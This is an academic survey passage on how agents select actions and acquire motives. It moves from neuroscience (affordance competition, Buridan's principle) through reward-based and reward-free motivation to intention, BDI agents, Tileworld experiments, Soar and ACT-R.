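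All of this work treats the competing actions as already specified and addresses only how one of them is selected. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek questioned this separation of specification from selection in 2007 with his *affordance competition hypothesis*. An affordance is an opportunity for action in the surroundings, such as a cup to grasp. According to Cisek, the brain uses visual information to prepare several possible movements at once, and these partly prepared movements compete while information about goals and rewards favours some over others. In his account, specifying how to move and selecting which movement to make are parts of one process.

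Cisek's hypothesis opposes an older picture in which perception describes the world, a central system decides what to do, and a motor system works out how to do it. *How action selection can be embodied* calls this the "sandwich model" and rejects it because there is abundant evidence against it. Theories that replace it have no decision centre, so they have to explain how an agent decides without one. One difficulty for the model is that the same brain area often seems to belong to several layers. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* gives the example of an area in the parietal cortex of monkeys that different researchers have said controls gaze, represents space or represents expected utility.

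Cisek and John Kalaska had reported more direct evidence in 2005. They showed monkeys two possible targets for a reach, and later a signal that identified the correct one. While the monkeys waited, cells in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, were active for both directions. After the signal, the activity for the wrong direction faded. If the monkeys had decided first and planned afterwards, those cells should have been silent until the signal.

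*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025) reports an experiment on people whose results fit Cisek's hypothesis. Participants took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when there was only one. They were also better at cancelling the reach when a signal told them to stop, however late that signal came. The paper proposes that two half-prepared reaches weaken each other, so neither easily becomes strong enough to start. But a slow response of any kind leaves more time to cancel it, so the results also fit the possibility that people decide first, slowly, and then plan.

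The hypothesis still gives the basal ganglia a role. *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops* describes a version in which the cortex prepares the competing movements, and other regions, including part of the basal ganglia, evaluate them and bias the competition. The disagreement with Redgrave and colleagues is about where the competition is settled. In 2017, David Thura and Cisek reported recordings from an output region of the basal ganglia in monkeys that were choosing between two targets. They concluded that the basal ganglia control how urgently the animal commits to a reach target, not which target it selects. This is hard to reconcile with a central switch that chooses between two reaches. It is easier to reconcile with a switch that chooses between activities as different as eating and escape, which involve systems much further apart. Redgrave and colleagues mainly had this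 second kind of choice in mind.

Engineers can get similar behaviour whether a robot chooses an action in one step or two. Cisek thinks a brain does it in one, through affordance competition. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* imitates this competition in two steps, with a quick search for promising actions followed by a second search that refines them.

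### When nothing tips the balance

At every dopamine level that Prescott and colleagues tried, their model failed to select cleanly between two strong, evenly matched bids. Aristotle mentioned a similar tie, in which a man who is exactly as hungry as he is thirsty stands midway between food and drink and therefore stays where he is. The later version, in which an ass starves between two identical bales of hay, is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although the ass does not appear in his surviving works.

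The story seems to show that an agent with equally good reasons for two acts cannot do either. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser replied in *Picking and Choosing* (1977) that people constantly face such situations and cope with them. A shopper who wants one tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer any particular one, yet she takes one. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser called this *picking*, and reserved *choosing* for cases in which the agent selects an option because she prefers it.

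An agent can select an option without preferring it to the others, because its selection mechanism can have a bias unrelated to the options' merits. A shopper with no preference among several tins may take the nearest one, or the one she happened to look at first. A program that takes the maximum can break a tie by keeping whichever act it examined first. The mechanism thesis can account for these cases, but they are a problem for anyone who thinks that a preference between the options must explain every selection.

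In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984 and published in 2012, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no physical device can guarantee to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously. Suppose an ass has five minutes to reach one of two bales of hay 10 metres apart. If it starts at either bale, it is still there after five minutes. Lamport assumed that the ass's final position depends continuously on its starting point, so that a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it ends up. As the starting point moves from the left bale to the right, the final position must then pass through every point between them. So from some starting points the ass is still between the bales when the time is up. The same argument applies if it has an hour or a week.

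A tie-breaking rule does not solve the problem, because applying it requires another discrete decision about a continuous quantity. To follow the rule "If the bales are equally attractive, go left", the ass must determine whether they are equally attractive. A bonus for the current activity only changes where the tie occurs. In the earlier example, the animal that is eating has trouble when hunger plus 0.15 equals thirst, instead of when hunger equals thirst. A computer that works with whole numbers still has the problem, because some part of it has to turn a continuous voltage into a 0 or a 1.

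Lamport's argument rules out a guarantee of deciding within a fixed time, but it does not make long delays likely. The same problem arises in computer circuits when two signals arrive at almost the same moment and the circuit must determine which came first. The chance that the circuit has not settled falls exponentially with time. If an animal's chance of remaining undecided halved every tenth of a second, it would be less than one in a million after two seconds.

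## Where motives come from

A selection mechanism chooses among motives that already exist, so it doesn't explain how an agent acquires them. According to Cogsweb Project's *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*, artificial intelligence programs tend to have a single top-level goal that everything else serves. People have many wishes, fears, principles and ambitions, so we need to know what processes can produce new ones.

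Sloman described two ways an agent can come to have a motive. In *reward-based motivation*, the agent adopts a motive because it expects a reward for achieving it. In *architecture-based motivation*, a mechanism creates a motive in response to what is going on, whether or not the agent expects to gain anything. Sloman rejected the common assumption that all motives are reward-based.

In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, a reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. The agent learns to maximize the total of these numbers, usually giving less weight to later ones. Suppose a rat works like this and receives 1 for food and 0 for everything else. After it finds food in the left arm of a maze, it raises its estimate of what turning left at the junction is worth. It then raises its estimate for the corridor that leads to the junction,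 and so acquires a motive to go down it. On the reward-based view, we could trace every motive the rat has back to a reward in the same way.

### A robot that rolls a ball

In Sloman's minimal design, a robot forms desires without rewards. Perception fills a store of current beliefs. A second mechanism copies one of these beliefs, perhaps with changes, into a store of desires. A third selects a desire and passes it to a planner, and the robot carries out the resulting plan.

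Suppose that a robot with wheels and an arm sees a ball roll across the floor and stop near a wall.

| Stage | What the mechanism does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Adds items to the store of beliefs | "The ball rolled from the chair to the wall at 10.02"; "The door is shut" |
| Copying | Takes one belief, removes the time and places, and writes the rest into the store of desires | "The ball rolls" |
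| Selection | Passes one desire to the planner | "The ball rolls" is now the goal |
| Planning | Works out steps from the present situation to the goal | Drive to the wall, lower the arm, push the ball |
| Action | Carries out the steps | The ball rolls |

The copied item has a different causal role in each store. As a belief it records something that happened, and as a desire it makes the robot bring about something similar. The copier could also change the item in other ways. If it inserted "not", the robot would try to keep the ball still. If it copied "The door is shut" unchanged, the robot would have nothing to do until someone opened the door.

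No part of this robot predicts or registers a reward. The copier could pick beliefs at random, and the selector could pick desires the same way. The planner predicts whether a push will make the ball roll, but not how good that would be. When the ball rolls, the robot does not become more likely to copy similar beliefs in future.

The robot does not adopt desires in order to be rewarded for satisfying them. An engineer would probably add a check that signals when the robot has satisfied a desire and removes that desire from the store. A reward theorist might call this signal a reward of 1 for success. But an agent that adopted desires for the sake of such signals would favour easy ones, such as wanting a door to be shut when it already is, and this robot has no such tendency.

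The copier resembles a reflex, because a trigger makes it produce a desire without any further reason. The desire specifies a result, and the planner can find a way to reach it that suits the circumstances. If the ball has rolled behind a box, the robot can move the box first, and if its first push fails, it can try from another side. A simpler machine without a planner, which swung its arm whenever it saw a ball roll, would succeed only if the ball happened to be within reach.

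The robot also shows how an agent can acquire a desire that does not derive from an earlier one, by copying an item from one store to another. This is compatible with Sinhababu's claim that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones, because such copying is not reasoning.

### Why the mechanism exists and whom it benefits

Evolution might favour something like the copier. Young animals that tried to reproduce events they had seen would learn how objects move, and might use this knowledge years later to catch prey. A kitten that chases a ball need not be trying to become a better hunter, or even expect anything good from the chase. The benefit to its ancestors would explain why kittens have the mechanism, but the mechanism itself may only turn the sight of a moving ball into a desire to catch it.

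Sloman separated three questions: why a motive-producing mechanism exists, what it does, and whom it benefits. Evolution is only one possible origin. An engineer could install such a mechanism in a robot to collect data about rolling objects, and the engineer would benefit. A proofreader who learns at work to look for misprints may find she wants to correct every menu she reads. Illness can also produce a mechanism that benefits nobody, as when a man keeps wanting to check a lock he knows is secure.

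An evolved mechanism can give an animal a motive that benefits another animal instead. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick, for example, helps the cuckoo and greatly harms its own reproduction. Warblers have the mechanism because it usually makes them feed their own young.

### Rewards from evolution

Reward theorists can accept all this and add that evolution works by giving animals rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) developed this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by separating reward from *fitness*. In their simulations, fitness was a score for an agent's whole life. The agent did not learn directly from this score but from a reward function, which assigned a number to each state. They defined the best reward function as the one that led to the highest average fitness across the environments an agent might face.

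In their first experiment, agents lived on a grid of 6 by 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped an agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one assigned these rewards:

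| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst in this way. If the penalty was too large, avoiding thirst was so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

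The second experiment produced something like play. Closed boxes held food, which escaped unless an agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes that were still empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

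Singh and colleagues showed that a reward-based theory can explain activities with no immediate use. They pointed out that reward signals always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, so the theory does not require anyone to give it rewards. Like the ball-rolling robot, an agent that opens empty boxes does not need to know what the activity is good for.

The two agents still work differently. The one with the boxes stores an estimate of what each action is worth in each state, and updates it after every step:

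new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the best next action)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ (0.99 in these experiments) makes later rewards count for less. If an engineer set every reward to 0, all the estimates would shrink towards 0 as the agent gained experience, and the agent would lose its tendency to open boxes. The ball-rolling robot has no reward signal, so it would behave as before.

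We cannot tell from the simulations whether evolution would favour rewards over a mechanism like the copier. Singh and colleagues tested only agents that learn from reward and varied only the reward function, so they could not have found an agent that did better without one.

### Curiosity as a reward

Psychologists call an activity *intrinsically motivated* when an animal or person does it for its own sake. Barto, Singh and Chentanez argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* that what we learn this way is essential for becoming competent at a wide range of practical problems. Douglas Lenat's AM, an early program with a kind of intrinsic motivation, looked for interesting mathematical concepts. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the use of reinforcement learning for intrinsic motivation to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced a form of artificial curiosity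 in the early 1990s.

One way to build a curious agent is to reward it whenever its predictions improve. Suppose a robot pushes a ball and predicts where the ball will stop. Its error is 40 centimetres on the first push, 25 on the second and 24 on the third, so it earns a reward of 15 and then 1. It would soon do better to turn to something else. It also would not spend long watching random flashes on a screen, because its predictions of them would never improve.

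Sloman's minimal robot could never stop wanting to roll the ball. An engineer could prevent this by making the copier ignore beliefs it had copied recently, or copy only beliefs about events that the robot had failed to predict. The second method would require the robot to measure how surprising an event was, and a reward theorist might call this measurement a reward.

Whether a robot's measure of surprise is a reward depends on how the robot uses it. A reward is a quantity that an agent learns or plans to increase. A measure of surprise that only triggers the copier is more like salience. Eating becomes more salient as an animal gets hungrier, but the animal does not try to make itself hungrier to raise that salience. Similarly, a robot with a surprise trigger would respond to surprising events but would not look for more of them unless it also had a motive to do so.

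Some reinforcement learning researchers also doubt that expected reward fully explains motivation. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan writes that the standard approach treats motivation as a prediction of total future reward, and that careful experiments on animals show this is incomplete. That does not establish that animals have motives without any reward, since the theory might only need a second kind of reward process.

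### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. Their main evidence from working systems is AlphaZero, a program that learned many aspects of Go although its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

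Critics have questioned how much the hypothesis claims. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes Silver and colleagues for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University treat the article more sympathetically, as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could be one formulation of the whole problem of intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the idea that the reward can be a single number.

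The hypothesis is about abilities, which matters more for the dispute about motives. Silver and colleagues say explicitly that it is neutral about how the agent works inside. A squirrel with a dozen separate motive-producing mechanisms and no internal reward would fit the hypothesis if it behaved in ways that kept its hunger low. They also agree with part of Sloman's case, arguing that the ability to predict observations does not provide a principle for selecting actions.

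### Describing any behaviour as reward-seeking

One could reply more generally that the ball-rolling robot must be maximising some reward, since we can always find one that fits its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Silver and colleagues concede that one can encode any behaviour this way, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger. By the same construction, a falling stone perfectly maximises a reward for falling, so we cannot learn from it how the stone or the robot works.

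An agent has a mechanism for computing reward only if some state inside it varies with the reward and affects what it later learns or does. A reward function that an observer uses to describe the agent's behaviour need not correspond to any such state. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* similarly argues that psychologists often explain behaviour by "motivation" without specifying the mental computations that produce it. Saying that a child rolls a ball because rolling it is rewarding explains the behaviour only if "rewarding" means more than that the child tends to roll the ball.

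Some reward descriptions could not correspond to a mechanism in any real agent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examined Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. They represented a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and assumed at first only that the preferences satisfy four standard axioms, one of which is that they do not go round in a circle. Each history *h* then has a utility u(h), and we can define the reward for a further step *t* as the change in utility:

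r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If an agent starts at 0 and its first three steps take it to histories worth 3, 2 and 7, its rewards are the changes in value, 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. Rewards defined this way always add up to the value of the latest history, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, so an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

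Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. To guarantee these, Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom. Roughly, it requires that putting the same event before two possible futures never reverses the agent's preference between them, though it may weaken it. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, but prefers coffee if she has already had tea, breaks this rule. Including what she has already drunk in the description of her present state would fix this, but she would then need some record of it to compute the reward.

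Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They imagined a designer, Alice, who chooses rewards to convey a task to a learner, Bob. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or of sequences of events. For example, Alice might want Bob to pick any of four directions on a grid and always move that way. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

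A smaller example shows why. Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms whatever he does, and presses either a red or a blue button in each. Alice will accept red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse, but not the same colour in both. Let *a* and *b* be the total value of always pressing red and always pressing blue in the first room, and let *c* and *d* be the same for the second. The four policies have these values:

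- red then blue (acceptable): a + d
- blue then red (acceptable): b + c
- red in both (unacceptable): a + c
- blue in both (unacceptable): b + d

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones, whatever rewards Alice chooses.

Alice could solve the problem by making the reward depend on which button Bob pressed last, or by using a reward made up of several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* reports that any set of deterministic policies (those that always select the same action in the same state) can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that the goals this extra flexibility allows break at least one of their axioms.

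These limits weaken the reward theorist's reply less than they may seem to, because they mostly concern sets and rankings, and an observer of one robot has only one policy to describe. If Bob always presses red in the first room and blue in the second, Armstrong and Mindermann's construction still fits him. In the one case where Abel and colleagues could not express a single policy, two policies differed only in a state the agent never reached, so no observer would see the difference. The reply is therefore correct for an agent that always does the same thing in the same state, but that is no evidence that the agent computes a reward.

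### Possible designs and actual animals

Sloman claimed to show that motives without rewards are possible, but did not claim that any animal has them. One workable design is enough to refute the view that an agent must expect a reward to acquire a motive. Someone who thinks only that animals happened to evolve with this requirement can accept the design and still ask for evidence that any animal has motives without rewards.

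Watching animals play will not easily show whether they have something like a copier or find it rewarding to improve their predictions. A toddler who sees a ball roll and then pushes it may be doing so for either reason. Even if she pushes the first ball she sees, before anything could have rewarded her for it, that would not rule out the second explanation, because a child with an inborn reward for learning could do the same if she could foresee that a push would teach her something.

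Experimenters could block an animal's reward signals and see whether it still acquired new motives. But if the animal stopped playing, it might still have the motive to play and be unable to act on it. Prescott and colleagues' robot hardly moved at very low levels of simulated dopamine, although its hunger and fear were intact.

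## How motive selection fits into a whole agent

An agent that keeps forming new motives soon has more than it can act on, or even think about. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, took up this problem in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), responding to a criticism by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had pointed out that human thinking nearly always serves several motives at once, while the programs meant to simulate it did not. Simon agreed and described what a designer would have to add.

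Simon assumed that the brain is basically *serial*, doing only a few things at a time. He estimated that the processes that run in a tenth of a second affect about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. Memorising a pair of unrelated nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds, and not much else can happen meanwhile. Simon's assumption understates how much a brain does in parallel, since a rat's circuits for eating, drinking and escape can all be active at once. But his design problem arises as long as attention is limited. A person has many goals but can attend to only a few at a time, and the world keeps changing while she acts on them.

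### Queues and interrupts

Simon's first device is a queue, which holds any new goal until the agent has finished with the current one. This prevents dithering, but it works only if the current goal comes to an end. Simon listed four ways this can happen. A chess player looking for a move might stop when she finds checkmate, or when she finds something good enough, such as a move that wins a pawn. She might also run out of patience after five minutes and play the best move so far, or give up because every method she knows has failed.

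A queue can serve any number of needs if meeting them takes only a small part of the agent's time and each goal joins the queue early enough. For example, an animal might be able to survive 48 hours without water and may need 6 hours to find some. If the goal ahead of drinking could take 10 hours, the animal has to add drinking to the queue within 32 hours of its last drink.

A timetable of this kind doesn't help with a fire or a predator, so Simon's second device is an *interrupt*. It requires a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions while the agent does other things and can set the current activity aside. The agent may later resume the activity or abandon it. Simon thought that three kinds of event interrupt people: sudden changes in their surroundings, bodily needs that are close to critical, and memories that make them anxious.

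He identified this mechanism with much of what we call emotion. A sudden loud noise replaces a person's current goals and arouses the nerves that control her heartbeat and breathing, and she feels that arousal as fear. Practice makes interruptions rarer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one can ride and talk. Behaviour becomes disorganised if interruptions come too often for any response to get under way.

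Simon's argument shows that an agent with urgent needs requires an interrupt mechanism. But an interrupt can work without any feeling, so the argument does not show that the agent must have emotions in the ordinary sense, which is the inference Sloman criticised.

### Importance, urgency and insistence

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) develops Simon's ideas into a fuller design. In it, *motive generators* produce motives and *motive comparators* help to order them. A person has many generators that work independently.

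Beaudoin and Sloman also used several measures of a motive instead of a single strength. *Importance* is how much achieving the goal matters. A goal can have little importance even when it serves a very important purpose. For example, someone who must get to a hospital and could take any of three buses has little need to catch a particular one. *Urgency* concerns time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left, after which the goal is worthless. Urgency is more gradual for a student whose essay loses 5 marks for each day it is late. It can also fall and rise again, as when a gardener misses the sowing season and waits for the next one.

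*Insistence* is a motive's power to get attention. A mechanism computes it very quickly, as a rough guide to importance and urgency, before the agent has thought about the motive. The agent may then also weigh the drawbacks of pursuing the goal and look for opportunities, which are situations that make the goal easier to achieve.

A highly insistent motive need not lead to action. Luc Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest, in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* (2026), separates insistence from *intensity*, the tendency to produce behaviour. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have a thought of harming someone she loves that keeps taking over her attention, yet it horrifies her and she has little or no tendency to act on it. Conversely, a man may judge it very important to lose weight although the goal seldom comes to mind. Competition for attention is thus partly separate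 from competition for control of the muscles. In the work of Redgrave and colleagues, salience settles the competition for the muscles.

Redgrave and colleagues also assumed that the brain converts different needs to a common scale. Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that this works when people assess their motives deliberately. One goal may be good for a woman's health and another for her friendships, and she may have no scale on which to compare them. They added that a common scale would make her preferences transitive, meaning that if she preferred A to B and B to C, she would prefer A to C. They claimed that people's preferences are not always transitive. A defender of the common scale could blame such cases on mistakes or a change of mood between comparisons. But if Beaudoin and Sloman are right, comparators will sometimes leave two motives unranked, and an agent with one body will still need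 some way to act on one of them first.

### Smoke while writing a letter

A woman is writing a letter that has to catch the five o'clock post, and it is twenty past four. She smells smoke.

**Generation.** The smell triggers one of her motive generators to produce the motive "find out whether something is burning". Another generator has just produced "have a cup of tea".

**Filtering.** Each motive must pass a filter to get her attention. If the filter's threshold is 0.5, and the tea has an insistence of 0.2 and the smoke 0.8, the tea stays out of her thoughts but the smoke interrupts her. The threshold varies with what she is doing. If she were giving someone first aid, it might rise to 0.9, and she would not think about the smoke until it got thicker. That could be disastrous, but the filter has to risk such mistakes because it works from rough estimates. Working out the importance of every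 motive properly would use up the attention that the filter is meant to protect.

**Assessment.** She now considers the motive. A fire would matter far more than the letter and would get worse every minute. She has forty minutes left for the letter, and looking in the kitchen would take one minute.

**Adoption.** She decides to investigate, so the motive becomes an intention. She still intends to post the letter, but she has suspended that intention.

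**Scheduling.** She could think about where the smoke is coming from, whom to telephone or how to finish her paragraph. Thinking takes time, so something must determine which question she considers first, as well as the order in which she acts.

**Planning.** She only needs to plan as far as going to the kitchen and looking at the stove. Until she knows more, planning further would waste time.

**Execution.** She walks to the kitchen and keeps checking what she finds against what she expected. The stove is off. Through the window she sees a neighbour burning leaves.

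**Abandonment.** Nothing in the house is on fire, so she drops the intention and whatever she adopted for its sake, such as fetching the fire blanket. To do this she needs some record of which actions serve which motives. Then she goes back to her letter.

Motives do not always pass through these stages in this order. She may plan for a very insistent motive before assessing it, and a motive she rejects may come back later.

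The filter is especially relevant to the difference between the mechanism thesis and the motive thesis because it selects which motives the agent will consider without relying on a further motive. If every selection among motives required a further motive, selecting that motive would require another, and so on without end. So at some point a mechanism has to select without relying on a motive.

Beaudoin and Sloman planned to test their design in a simulated nursery. Robot babies could fall into ditches, run out of battery power or injure one another when crowded. Simple robot nannies would report these problems to a nursemaid with too little processing capacity to respond to every report. Beaudoin was still writing the program, so the proposal explains what each part is for but gives no results.

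### Why intentions are a further control state

The woman might want both to finish the letter this evening and to go to the cinema, even though she knows she has time for only one. It is reasonable for her to have both desires, but not to intend to do both. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play their own part in practical reasoning and that we cannot reduce them to beliefs and desires. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for an agent with limited time to think.

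In their design, an intention poses problems for later reasoning and rules out some options. Someone who intends to read a certain book today has to work out whether to borrow it from the library or buy it, and she normally ignores any option that conflicts with what she already intends. What a plan rules out depends on how much of it she has filled in. If she plans to buy the book, she can still spend all her cash on lunch until she decides to pay for the book in cash.

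An intention is desire-like by Sloman's definition, because it starts and maintains processes. But an intention also lets the agent stop considering most alternatives. The strength of a desire does not explain this, because she would have to compare even a very strong desire with each new rival. This is a problem for a Humean who takes Sloman's definition to show that an intention is just a strong desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

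An agent that never reconsidered its intentions would replace a part even after finding that it was not broken. Bratman and colleagues therefore added an override, which makes the agent reconsider an intention when a conflicting option meets certain conditions. They called an agent *cautious* if it reconsiders when such an option arises and *bold* if it keeps to its intention. In their example, a computer-repair robot called Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display, and what she does next depends on what she finds.

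| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the thinking delayed her next job |
| She could repair the old tube, but it is near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because she ends up with her original plan |
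| A spare tube of another type, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, because comparing would have cost more than she gained |

Ideally, Rosie would reconsider her plan exactly when it was worth doing, but Bratman and colleagues held that no designer can achieve this. They also noted that if she reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, whatever triggered the reconsideration would already have settled the question, and she might as well change her plan at once. A real override has to use signs that are easier to check. For example, Rosie could follow a rule of reconsidering whenever she might save an expensive part, though this will sometimes waste her time. Like the filter on motives, the override controls when the agent deliberates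 without itself deliberating.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave an engineering argument for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions as three separate components. They considered a system that manages aircraft arriving at an airport. At any moment it could have an aircraft change speed, take a shorter path or hold. To select among these options, it needs beliefs, which are its information about the aircraft and the wind. It also needs desires, which are its objectives and their priorities, and it may be unable to achieve all of its objectives.

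The third component is necessary because the wind can change while the system is calculating or while an aircraft is following its instructions. Under classical decision theory, the system should recalculate after every change, which could leave it little time to act. An ordinary program would run to the end regardless of what had changed. If the system stores its latest selection as an intention, it can keep to it and reconsider only when something significant happens.

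Rao and Georgeff's agent repeats a short loop. In slightly simplified form, with a label for what each line does, it is:

```
set up beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    options = options raised by recent events      [information]
    chosen  = deliberate(options)                  [SELECTION]
    add chosen to intentions                       [stores the selection]
    do the next intended action, if there is one   [starts an action]
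    record new events                              [information]
    drop whatever has been achieved                [information, then control]
    drop whatever has become impossible            [information, then control]
```

For the woman with the letter, the smell of smoke is a recent event. Her options might include checking the kitchen and opening a window, and the second line of the loop selects one.

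If an engineer changed that line so that it never chose anything, the agent would carry out its existing intentions and then start nothing new, though it would keep recording events and listing options. This illustrates Sloman's claim well, but the division is less neat than it looks in the loop. In Rao and Georgeff's practical version, each plan has a trigger and a condition, and the agent considers a plan only when both hold, so some selection happens before it lists its options. They also accepted that an agent might have beliefs, desires and intentions without storing them separately.

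The last two lines determine how long an agent keeps an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three policies. A *blindly committed* agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A *single-minded* agent lets its beliefs change and drops intentions accordingly. An *open-minded* agent will also drop an intention because its desires have changed.

Their own air-traffic system, OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport, used the single-minded policy for the landing order. It kept to an order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its landing time, the system did not recalculate.

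### How often to reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how committed an agent should be to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent tries to score points from holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent planned a route and followed it to the end, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long the agents took to plan, and compared each agent's score with the points available.

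The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, but the cautious ones could overtake them when it changed quickly and planning did not take too long. For example, suppose a hole is 10 steps away, each step takes 1 unit of time and planning takes 2. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 units, while an agent that plans again before every step needs 10 × 3 = 30. But if the hole disappears when the bold agent is halfway there, the agent wastes another 5 steps walking to an empty square. If planning took no time, both agents would arrive after 10 units, and the cautious one would stop heading for a hole once it had disappeared.

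Martha Pollack, who had designed Rosie with Bratman and Israel, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. In her richer version of Tileworld, agents also had to refuel, and they earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The agents ranged from the most committed, which seldom reconsidered a plan before completing it, to the least committed, which stopped to weigh up every change it noticed. She ran 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock.

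The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change, but the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. The benefit of commitment peaked at rates between these two. The t statistic, which measures the difference between the two agents relative to the variation between trials, was 1.1 at the slowest rate (1), 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 at the fastest (60). Beyond a certain point, extra commitment made no difference.

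Pollack explained the rise and fall by comparing the time an agent saves by ignoring new options with the value of the opportunities it misses. In a slow world few new options appear, so ignoring them saves little time. As the world speeds up, ignoring them saves more. But in a very fast world the agent can complete only a small share of its possible tasks, so it loses more with each opportunity it misses.

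Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no world in which the least committed agent did best. One possible reason is that her most committed agent still reconsidered occasionally, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent could keep walking towards a hole that had disappeared. Both experiments support Bratman and colleagues' view that an agent can gain by ignoring some of its options. But the best degree of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long thinking takes, so we cannot use Tileworld to determine it for a person or an aircraft system.

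### The selecting step in Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are *cognitive architectures*, programs that model the general organisation of a mind rather than a single skill. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. Soar stores its long-term knowledge largely as if-then rules, and all the rules that fit the present situation take effect together. Some rules add facts, while others propose *operators*, which are possible next steps in thought or action, or add *preferences* about them, such as "acceptable", "reject" or "better than". A fixed decision procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator.

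In the case of the letter, one rule might propose "keep writing" and another "check the kitchen". If a third rule ranks checking higher, the procedure selects checking. Without the third rule, the two operators tie and Soar reaches an *impasse*. It then creates a subgoal to break the tie and uses other knowledge, for instance by working out what would happen after each operator. If this produces a preference, Soar can store a new rule that prevents the same impasse in future. If a rule instead marks the two operators as indifferent, Soar picks one at random.

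Soar can reason about what to do next. Its conclusions can change what it does because the decision procedure, which is not one of the rules, reads preferences.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed, keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules, or *productions*, in another. Several productions may match the situation, but only one can take effect at a time, and each takes roughly 50 milliseconds. ACT-R adds random noise to each production's utility and selects the matching production with the highest total. The probability of selecting each one approximately follows the exponential rule for "noisily rational" choice, with utilities divided by a number that reflects the amount of noise. If that number is 1, ACT-R selects a production for checking the kitchen with a utility of 6 over one for writing with a utility of 5 about 73 per cent of the time.

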